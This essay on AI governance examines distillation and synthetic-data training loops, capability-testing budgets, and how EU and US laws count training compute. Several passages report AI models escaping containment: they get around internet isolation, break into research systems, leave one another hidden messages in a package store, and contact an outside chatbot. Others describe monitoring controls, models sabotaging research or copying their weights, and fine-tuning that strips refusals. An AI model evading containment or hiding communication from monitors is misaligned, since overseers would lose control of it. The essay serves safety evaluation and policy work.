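In a synthetic-data pipeline, a model with a large inference budget writes solutions, the developer keeps the good ones, and the next model trains on them as a student trains on a teacher's answers. The new model is meant to get the same results with less compute per answer. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where software can check solutions. Ord suggests in an essay for Forethought that it could also work for less clear-cut subjects. A model could write many essays, edit each several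 times, and keep only those it rates highly for originality, insight and accuracy.

Developers want such data because good text is scarce. According to court documents that Ord cites, Meta's Llama 3 team decided to train on LibGen, a pirate library, because the team could not reach GPT-4's level without it. Yet the indexed web still held about 30 times as many tokens as a GPT-4-level training run uses, which suggests that only high-quality text was scarce.

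### One round of amplifying and distilling

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 1,000 programming tasks in a single attempt. Making 20 independent attempts at each task amplifies this to a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one success. The developer checks all 20,000 attempts and finds about 1,000 correct solutions, covering about 640 tasks.

The developer then distills those solutions by training the next model on them. If the new model's single-attempt success rate on similar tasks rises to, say, 15%, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 96% of the time, and the developer can start a second round with harder tasks.

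Most of the compute in such a round goes into generating attempts. At a success rate of p, one correct solution takes 1/p attempts on average. If the model has N parameters and each attempt uses T tokens, generating those attempts takes 2NT/p operations. Training a model of the same size on the one correct solution takes 6NT operations. Generating the attempts therefore uses 1/(3p) times as much compute as the training step.

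| Single-attempt success rate | At least one success in 20 attempts | Generation compute relative to training on the successes | Chance that a tester's five runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 67× | 98% |
| 5% | 64% | 6.7× | 77% |
| 15% | 96% | 2.2× | 44% |
| 40% | over 99.9% | 0.8× | 8% |

The example is optimistic for the developer because it assumes that all the tasks are equally hard. Tasks that the model can never solve would add nothing to the training data, so the next model could solve them only if what it learned from the other tasks carried over.

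The example also assumes a perfect check. With a weak one, the next model would learn to make the mistakes that the check misses.

### Ord's second argument

Besides his argument about thresholds and users' inference compute, Ord devotes half of his essay to developers, who might use loops like this one to keep raising capability without larger pretraining runs. He models this process on AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind built in 2017.

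AlphaGo Zero's neural network estimated, for a given board position, how good each move was and who would win. DeepMind strengthened it with a search program that called the network thousands of times to explore moves and replies. Two copies with search played 25,000 games against each other, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's preferred moves and the games' results. The improved network then made the search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the cycle.

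Within 72 hours the program could beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. By then its estimated rating with search was 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional.

That gap of 2,130 points means, on the usual rating formula, that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. The loop had put a professional's skill into the weights, but a test of the network alone would have missed the far stronger system the developer had in-house.

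For a language model, Ord imagines starting with something like GPT-4o, amplifying it with long hidden reasoning, and training a new model to give the same final answers without the reasoning. Each round of this loop might take much less time than the wait between major pretraining runs. He was not at all sure it would work, since the loop might level off quickly, need ever larger models to absorb each round, or take years of engineering. Go is also unusually well suited to this approach because its rules determine who won every game, while most valuable work has no comparably clear way to judge results.

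### How much of the gain is longer reasoning

Later in 2025, Ord gave a reason to doubt the strongest version of this argument. According to Epoch AI's summary, he argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models use longer outputs well, and that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

Ord's evidence starts with two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. On AIME problems, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly recalls 2023 results showing that the company could unlock pretrained models' ability "to form their own chains of thought".

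Epoch AI replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's charts also had no numbers on their compute axes, so Ord had to read the ratios from the spacing. The charts don't show whether reinforcement learning raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. If it does, the trained model can solve problems that the untrained one would fail with any amount of inference, and the exchange rate understates the value of the training.

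If Ord is right, reinforcement learning has so far mostly produced models that need long reasoning to show what they can do, whereas his loop was supposed to remove that need. In that case, a tester who keeps an old token limit after a round of reinforcement learning could miss most of the improvement.

The early gains also barely show up in total training compute. If a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total rises by only 9%. The next tenfold increase adds 82%, and the one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. Companies may already have made the increases that add little to the total. Judging by the chart xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, the model's reinforcement learning took about as much compute as its pretraining.

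### Whether companies are running the loop

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of Ord's loop in public data. He could not observe the loop itself, but he found that its preconditions are in place. Overtrained small models and falling inference costs are making long worked solutions much cheaper to produce.

These trends are weak evidence that anyone is running it, because a company that only wanted cheaper answers for its customers would make the same choices. Better evidence would be successive models from one developer that solved more problems with equally short answers and no extra pretraining, along with a record of where their training data came from, which developers rarely publish.

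MIRI's proposed treaty accounts for gains after pretraining. It would ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, as well as training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if the post-training limit counted the compute used to generate text, a model using 50 billion parameters per token could write a trillion tokens before reaching it, enough for 100 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

### When to test a model that keeps training

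A capability test examines one saved version of a model. If the developer then continues reinforcement learning, the result describes a version it no longer uses. In the worked example, a tester who ran a task five times before the first round would have a 77% chance of seeing only failures. After two or three good rounds, without a new pretraining run, the single-attempt success rate might be 40%, and the chance of seeing only failures would fall to 8%.

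Training can also stop and restart. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Such a pause is a natural time to test the model, but a test happens only if someone decides to run it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it.

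### Work inside the company before release

METR warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model in internal use could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company, perhaps even during training. Tests before public release would not catch this. METR compared AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strong security begins long before deployment.

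OpenAI had such a case eighteen months later. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet in July 2026. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left one another messages in an internal store of software packages, which they also used to reach the internet.

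The main cause of the breach was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so tests tied to release might never have covered it. The breach happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. Testers need to contain a strong model when they give it a large budget and real tools, whether or not the company intends to sell it.

Developers can also run more inference than their customers. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and cites this as an example of research using larger set-ups than a public release does. Even an accurate test of what a customer could do with the model would be weak evidence of what its developer could do with 10,000 cooperating copies.

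### Where companies now place checks

A model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards to move between the three stages that OpenAI described in November 2026 (research, staff use and public release).

During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, and software automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop is faster than the response in September, when a model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. Monitoring software detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for hours before OpenAI stopped it.

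When staff start using the model, it leaves isolation and can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before staff get access, 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily staff can monitor it, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. It also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public. Before public release, it runs more safety tests, and for its most capable models it brings in outside testers.

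The first review therefore protects OpenAI's own systems from a model that staff are about to use. It does less to address Ord's loop, because a model can write training data for its successor without leaving isolation. Several rounds could pass before a review between stages. Documentation before each continued reinforcement-learning run would help if it included new capability results as well as evidence that the containment works.

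Outside evaluators have begun to get access earlier. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he runs, has also started working with embedded evaluators.

Anthropic has added a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

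The wait covers a finished model writing data or code for a more capable successor, but not reinforcement learning within the model's own training, because the 14 days start only when training ends. Staff can immediately use the model for other work, including general software that may later speed up capabilities research. Older models can continue capabilities research during the wait, and a cheaper model that doesn't advance the frontier has no wait.

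A 14-day wait per generation would slow AI progress very little. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for argument's sake that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. The six waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

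The wait could be more useful as time for testing. Two weeks is enough for many long agent runs if evaluators have access from the first day, but the commitment requires only a wait, without setting a result that the model must achieve. It also relies on Anthropic to say when training has ended. If the company resumed reinforcement learning on day 15 and produced a much stronger version a month later, it would have to decide whether that version was a new model that needed its own 14-day wait.

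## How laws and company frameworks decide which models are tested

The main AI laws use training compute to define which models their testing requirements cover, but they count it differently. The European Union includes compute that a developer uses to generate private training data. California and New York include compute for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. None of them includes the compute that trained a teacher model, or the compute users consume when they run a finished model.

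### What counts toward the EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, and only the higher one requires tests for dangerous capabilities. The European Commission normally treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The provider must then document the model and its test results, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models under a free open-source licence are exempt from the documentation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must then document the model even if it is open-source, and must also evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to comply.

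The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they set out how it will enforce the Act. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment. An annex gives examples.

| Use of compute | Counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Any training that changes the model's weights | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
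| Training older weights that the model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model (which scores answers during reinforcement learning) | No |
| Evaluations, and experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Users running the finished model | Not mentioned |

The second row covers much of the loop in which a model writes training data for its successor. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. In the earlier example, the EU's total would include both the compute a model used to generate solutions and the compute its successor used to train on them. The model solved 5% of its tasks, and generating the solutions took 6.7 times as much compute as training on them.

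A developer can reduce that total by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. That reason is reasonable for someone who downloads a dataset of unknown origin, but not for the developer that generated the data and knows where it came from.

Distillation leaves a much larger gap. Under the guidelines, the total for the 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier example is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 17% of the threshold, nearly all of it from running the teacher. Including the teacher's training would bring the total to almost four times the threshold.

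The exclusion applies no matter who owns the teacher model. An outsider who buys answers from another company's model should still count the compute used to generate them, because the data are private. The guidelines ask for estimates accurate to within 30%, which is hard for a customer who doesn't know the teacher's size. But the estimate would rarely change whether a model crosses the threshold. If MiniMax collected 325 billion tokens, the top of the range implied by Lambert's estimate, from a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token, generating them would have taken 2 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 3.25 × 10¹¹, or 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 1% of the threshold.

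### When a changed model is a new model

The Commission treats everything a provider develops from a large pretraining run as one model, before and after release, so resuming reinforcement learning does not create a new model. It expects the provider to assess a systemic-risk model continuously. The provider therefore has the same duties for a stronger version that appears a month after launch as for the first version.

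This broad definition might also cover some student models. The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. If a company cuts down its flagship's weights and retrains them to make a smaller model, the result looks like a later stage of the flagship. If the student has its own large pretraining run and learns only from the flagship's outputs, its developer can argue that a new model began with that run. The guidelines don't settle the point, and companies have a reason to prefer the second reading because it can free a student from the systemic-risk duties.

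A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a flagship trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone with the weights could therefore retrain the model with nine times the 10²⁵ FLOP that triggers the systemic-risk presumption, without taking on a provider's obligations. If the flagship's compute is unknown and the modifier cannot estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

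The Commission justifies the relative limit on the grounds that training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. That treats modifiers equally, but it has little to do with how dangerous a modification is. Someone could retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests, or to write exploits, with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach the limit today. It also reasons that the original provider cannot foresee what such a large modification would do, which implies that the provider's own tests should anticipate smaller modifications.

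### How the EU can reach a model below the line

A model can enter the EU's higher tier on grounds other than training compute. The Act covers any model with "high-impact capabilities", and the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A student model that matched its teacher could therefore face the full set of duties despite its small training run.

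However, someone must first notice that a model below the compute threshold might qualify, because its provider generally has no duty to report this unless the Commission makes further rules. A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold.

The Act also defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve. The standard is sensible for identifying frontier models, but it is a poor test of whether a model is dangerous. An open-weight model that can only do what the best closed model did six months ago does not meet it, even if that closed model was already dangerous. Designating models based on their impact could fill part of this gap, especially once a model has many users.

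### California and New York

California and New York set their threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the law firm Cooley in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. A model pretrained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold, but an equal amount of reinforcement learning would bring its total to 1.2 × 10²⁶.

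This wording handles gains from later training well. It is less clear than the EU's about synthetic data, because it lists stages of training and does not mention the compute another model uses to write the data. It may be stricter than the EU's about people who modify another developer's model. Read literally, it means that anyone who fine-tunes a flagship model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, however lightly, has a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

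New York's law originally covered distilled models too. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by distilling such a model. It applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for at least one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute overall. Hochul signed on condition that the legislature amend the law, and the March 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause and brought the law close to California's.

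Even a student trained with fairly modest compute would have exceeded the $5 million figure. The European Commission's sample calculations assume that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and that training uses half of that. On those assumptions, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes 2.8 million chip-hours, which costs more than $5 million at any price above about $1.80 an hour. The $100 million figure limited the clause much more. The clause would still have covered a frontier company's students, but not those of an outsider that had only ever trained cheap ones.

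New York's amendment also dropped annual independent audits and a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The laws in both states mostly require disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report summarising those assessments. Neither state prescribes a test or token budget, so each company decides in its own framework how much effort to put into testing.

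The state laws better cover a large teacher model that a company never sells. They require large developers to send regulators summaries of the catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally, normally every three months. Under the EU's rules, an internal model counts as on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others. It is unsettled whether training a student model for sale counts as such a use.

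Both states define catastrophic risk in terms of what a frontier model does. In one example, the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. If that help comes from a student model trained on the flagship's answers, and the student's own training run was too small to make it a frontier model, then no frontier model is directly involved. A company could assess its flagship as the law requires without considering what other developers' models could learn from it.

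### Bills in Congress

In July 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. A new official in the Commerce Department would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it but, under the July text, could not lower it.

That restriction fits badly with the bill's instruction that the official set the threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms and chips. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold over the two years between reviews. A model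 as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today would then need only about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous when stronger models exist, so raising the threshold would make sense only if the aim were to regulate just the few strongest models of the day.

The bill could address some gains from inference through its definition of a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding a feature. A mode that runs a thousand attempts at each task and picks the best could count as a new feature, and the Commerce official would have 180 days to write criteria. But the definition wouldn't cover a customer who runs the same thousand attempts with a short script, because the developer hasn't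 changed how it deploys the model. The definition also applies only to frontier models, so a student below 10²⁶ could gain the same mode without a new assessment.

A developer's duties would depend on its revenue and AI spending as well as on compute. Only a "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. Reviews by a licensed verification organisation would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, required $50 million in revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF. These thresholds spare start-ups paperwork, but they also exempt the developers who gain most from distillation, since its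 main attraction is its low cost.

By December three stronger proposals were before Congress: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act with sponsors from both parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release.

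Testing models before internal use would cover an unsold teacher model months before its students go on sale. Evaluators inside the company would also be well placed to see which models it distils and how much inference compute its staff use. The SAFE draft would let the government limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include compute for generating data. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

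These stronger powers make the definition of a covered model more important. Under a licensing system, a model that falls outside the definition would be released without the only government check, whereas under a law that only requires publishing a document, its developer just avoids some paperwork.

Congress has also considered distillation directly, but as a security problem for the teacher model. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff and Republican Senator Jim Banks, announced in July (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), would let AI developers share information about foreign distillation campaigns and coordinate their responses. This could help them stop a campaign early, or at least learn which skills a rival was collecting. The announcement includes no requirement to test the distilled model.

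### What prompts a test inside a company

Company frameworks can cover more than the laws, because a company does not need a trigger that outsiders can verify. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous capability level that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability, as well as enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant features. The last three are almost the same as the three changes in the FRONTIER Act.

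Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should use a model's most capable settings and try to approximate everything that a realistic adversary could get out of it. This covers inference compute spent on long runs and repeated attempts, but the framework sets no token budget, so a team could follow it with 5 million tokens or 500 million. The distillation trigger works only if every student model gets at least a quick test, because nobody can know that a student has gained an unexpected capability until someone has tested it.

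The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. The policy also called for a full assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

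A model distilled in-house from a flagship would normally have less effective compute than the flagship, so the compute trigger would not prompt a test of it. The calendar trigger is cruder but more useful here. Unlike any compute threshold, it prompts a new test when the weights are unchanged and only the tools, prompts or affordable token budgets have improved.

Both companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, relies on public risk reports every three to six months. Google DeepMind's recent model cards rely on a judgement about whether a model is materially better in dangerous domains. The company used this approach to clear several Flash models based on another model's results. A company making such a judgement can consider any source of capability, but it also decides, before testing, whether a test is worth running.

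### Four models under the rules

The table applies these rules to four invented cases. The flagship takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and uses a trillion parameters per token. The second model has 8 billion parameters and takes 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The third is a student distilled from the flagship. It takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its own to train and uses 50 billion parameters per token. In the last column, a user runs that student 1,000 times on each task.

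| Rule | Flagship | 8B model | Student | Student, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose tier (10²³) | Covered | Covered | Covered | No change |
| EU, systemic-risk presumption (10²⁵) | Covered | Not covered | Depends on how it learned | No change |
| California and New York (10²⁶) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | No change |
| New York's original text | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the developer had spent enough | No change |
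| FRONTIER Act, July text (10²⁶) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | No change |
| OpenAI's April 2025 framework | Covered | After a surprising gain | After a surprising gain | Depends on the testers' budget |

Every rule covers the flagship, but only the EU's lighter duties apply to the 8-billion-parameter model. That may be acceptable if the smaller model was trained on ordinary text, but it is harder to defend if the model was trained on a narrow, dangerous skill.

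The student's status in the EU depends on how it learned. With 50 billion parameters used per token, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train it on about 17 trillion tokens. If the student learned to match the flagship's probabilities on all of them, the flagship had to process the same text, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. The Commission's general rule appears to count that compute, which would put the student well over the threshold. If the flagship instead wrote 200 billion tokens of solutions for the student to train on, that adds only 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the student stays at about half the threshold. Yet those solutions may teach it more about a dangerous skill than 17 trillion tokens of general text would.

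Running the student repeatedly can change what it achieves, but changes nothing in any of the legal rows. If the student succeeds at a task 0.3% of the time, 1,000 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. Counting this inference toward the legal total would barely change the total, because at 10,000 tokens an attempt, the thousand attempts take about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one five-millionth of the student's own training compute. Lowering a threshold on total compute would not make it sensitive to a difference that small.

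### Is training compute still a good filter?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that regulators can apply it before the model exists. Companies allocate chips to a large training run well in advance, so the EU can require them to estimate its total compute before they start and notify the Commission if they expect to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. A capability test can only be run once there is a model, and by the time one shows that the model can attack company networks, the developer's staff may already be using it.

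Compute also gives a regulator one number that combines the model's size with the amount of training data. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one available for now. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can challenge the result by submitting benchmark scores to show that the model is not among the most advanced. It cannot use its safeguards as an argument, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there was none.

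This procedure works well for harmless models above the threshold, but there is no equivalent for dangerous models below it. The threshold therefore has to be low enough that few dangerous models fall below it.

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that regulators could not reliably choose such a threshold, because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and nobody could predict what models would be able to do at each scale. Hooker was writing about the EU's threshold and the 10²⁶ line in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025. Later events have mostly supported the claim that the relationship is changing. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale matched one of the strongest closed models at competition mathematics with roughly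 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below every threshold for systemic or catastrophic risk in the table. But Hooker's argument is stronger against treating compute as a measure of danger than against using it to decide whom to test first.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos accepted thresholds but described four ways around them that save training compute while keeping or improving capability: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and using more inference compute than usual. Legal texts now deal with fine-tuning and expansion fairly well. The American definitions and the EU's guidelines count later fine-tuning, and the EU also counts the compute behind any weights that a new model starts from, which covers expansion. Legal texts still mostly do not count reuse of a teacher model through its outputs, and they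 do not count inference compute after release at all.

A lower threshold would close part of that gap, since extra inference can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute on many reasoning tasks. A bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would set the US threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The investor David Sacks warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company agreed to revise it.

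Sacks has a point that training costs will fall. Under the Commission's assumptions about chips, and at $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. How much that matters depends on what the law requires. A licence that takes months could stop a small company from releasing a harmless model, whereas a few days of testing would cost little compared with the training run. Even a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would still miss a student model that learned mainly from written solutions.

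## Evaluations and release decisions that cover the other routes

Lowering the threshold on training compute cannot show what users will get from a finished model, or what another developer will teach its own model. Testers can find out much of this by using larger budgets, testing more models and retesting when circumstances change. Most of the methods already exist, and the main cost is inference compute.

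### Report a curve instead of a score

A tester can measure the success rate at every token budget with one set of runs by continuing each run to the largest budget and recording how many tokens each success took. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as the success rate at each budget, together with the rules of the test. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a minimum, and the tester should call the measurement unfinished.

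Similarly, AISI now runs frontier models at several compute budgets and treats a result as meaningful only once extra compute stops increasing what the model can do, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. The choice of budget can affect a release decision. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold for safeguards.

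The time a person needs for a task suggests where to set the cap. The Decoder reports that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. On The Last Ones, 100 million tokens cost roughly $80, so a billion would cost about $800 at the same rate. That price was for Claude Opus 4.6, and Bowley (2026) points out in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that Mythos costs five times as much per token. The 100-million-token run also took about ten hours, though testers can do many runs at once.

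Two techniques reduce the cost of testing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops testing where an estimate is precise or stable and continues where it is uncertain. The security company Irregular suggests tracking cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It starts high because few short runs succeed, falls as the budget for each run grows, then rises again once extra tokens only prolong runs that would fail anyway. The lowest point is a good guide to how much an economical attacker would spend on each run. But the measure is undefined when no run succeeds, which is when a tester most needs to know whether to continue.

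One objection to larger budgets is that they make results hard to compare over time, which is partly why AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its time-horizon series. Reporting the full curve largely solves this, because it includes the score at 2.5 million tokens, provided the agent software hasn't changed. Cost is a harder problem, and AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Some curves may also still be rising at the largest budget a tester can afford, so the tester needs another reason to stop.

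### Set the budget by who might misuse the model

Nobody can measure the most a model could ever do, because someone could always add compute or write better software. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking instead "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" Their classification of non-model gains shows which resources to consider.

Inference gain comes from using more compute on each task. Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, agent software or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. For example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. Asset gain comes from things that testers don't have, such as undisclosed software flaws or data on enhanced pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 1,000.

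A tester can buy the compute and imitate much of the software. Secret assets are harder to test because the governments that hold them must cooperate, and testers can learn little about one secret dataset from a result with another.

OpenAI ran this kind of test before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar compute budget, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to remove the model's refusals and improve its skills in biology and cybersecurity. Its biology scores rose substantially, but its cybersecurity scores barely changed. The modified models still did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold.

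The imagined attacker's budget also determines how many failed runs a tester needs. At the highest success rate p that n straight failures leave open at 95% confidence, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05, an attacker with k independent attempts would fail every time with probability 0.05^(k/n). To rule out an even chance of success, the tester therefore needs

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.5) ≈ 4.3 × k

For each task, the tester has to spend 4.3 times as much as the attacker could, whatever the model's price. That comes to $43,000 per task if the attacker is a criminal group with $10,000. If the attacker is a state with $10 million, the tester would need $43 million per task, which no evaluator is likely to spend. Ruling out even a 5% chance would take 58 times the attacker's budget.

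The main objection to this approach is that it relies on guesses about attackers. But it states those guesses openly, so others can at least criticize them, whereas picking a round number of tokens relies on the same guesses without stating them. The tester should set the budget in money and regularly recalculate how many tokens it buys, since the same sum buys more inference each year.

### Forecast beyond the tested range

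When direct tests are too expensive, a tester can try to predict rare successes from smaller samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked whether any of tens of thousands of prompts would draw out dangerous information if a few hundred had failed to. For each prompt, they measured the probability p of a harmful answer, which is often small but above zero even for prompts that seem to fail. They then converted it to a score:

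ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fitted that line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate, for example, the highest score among 100,000 prompts.

They tested this on Claude models with prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They never forecast across more than three orders of magnitude. All the prompts also came from the same source, whereas a real attacker would adapt. They could calculate most of the probabilities from the model's output with little compute, which isn't possible for an exploit that takes 50 million tokens to write.

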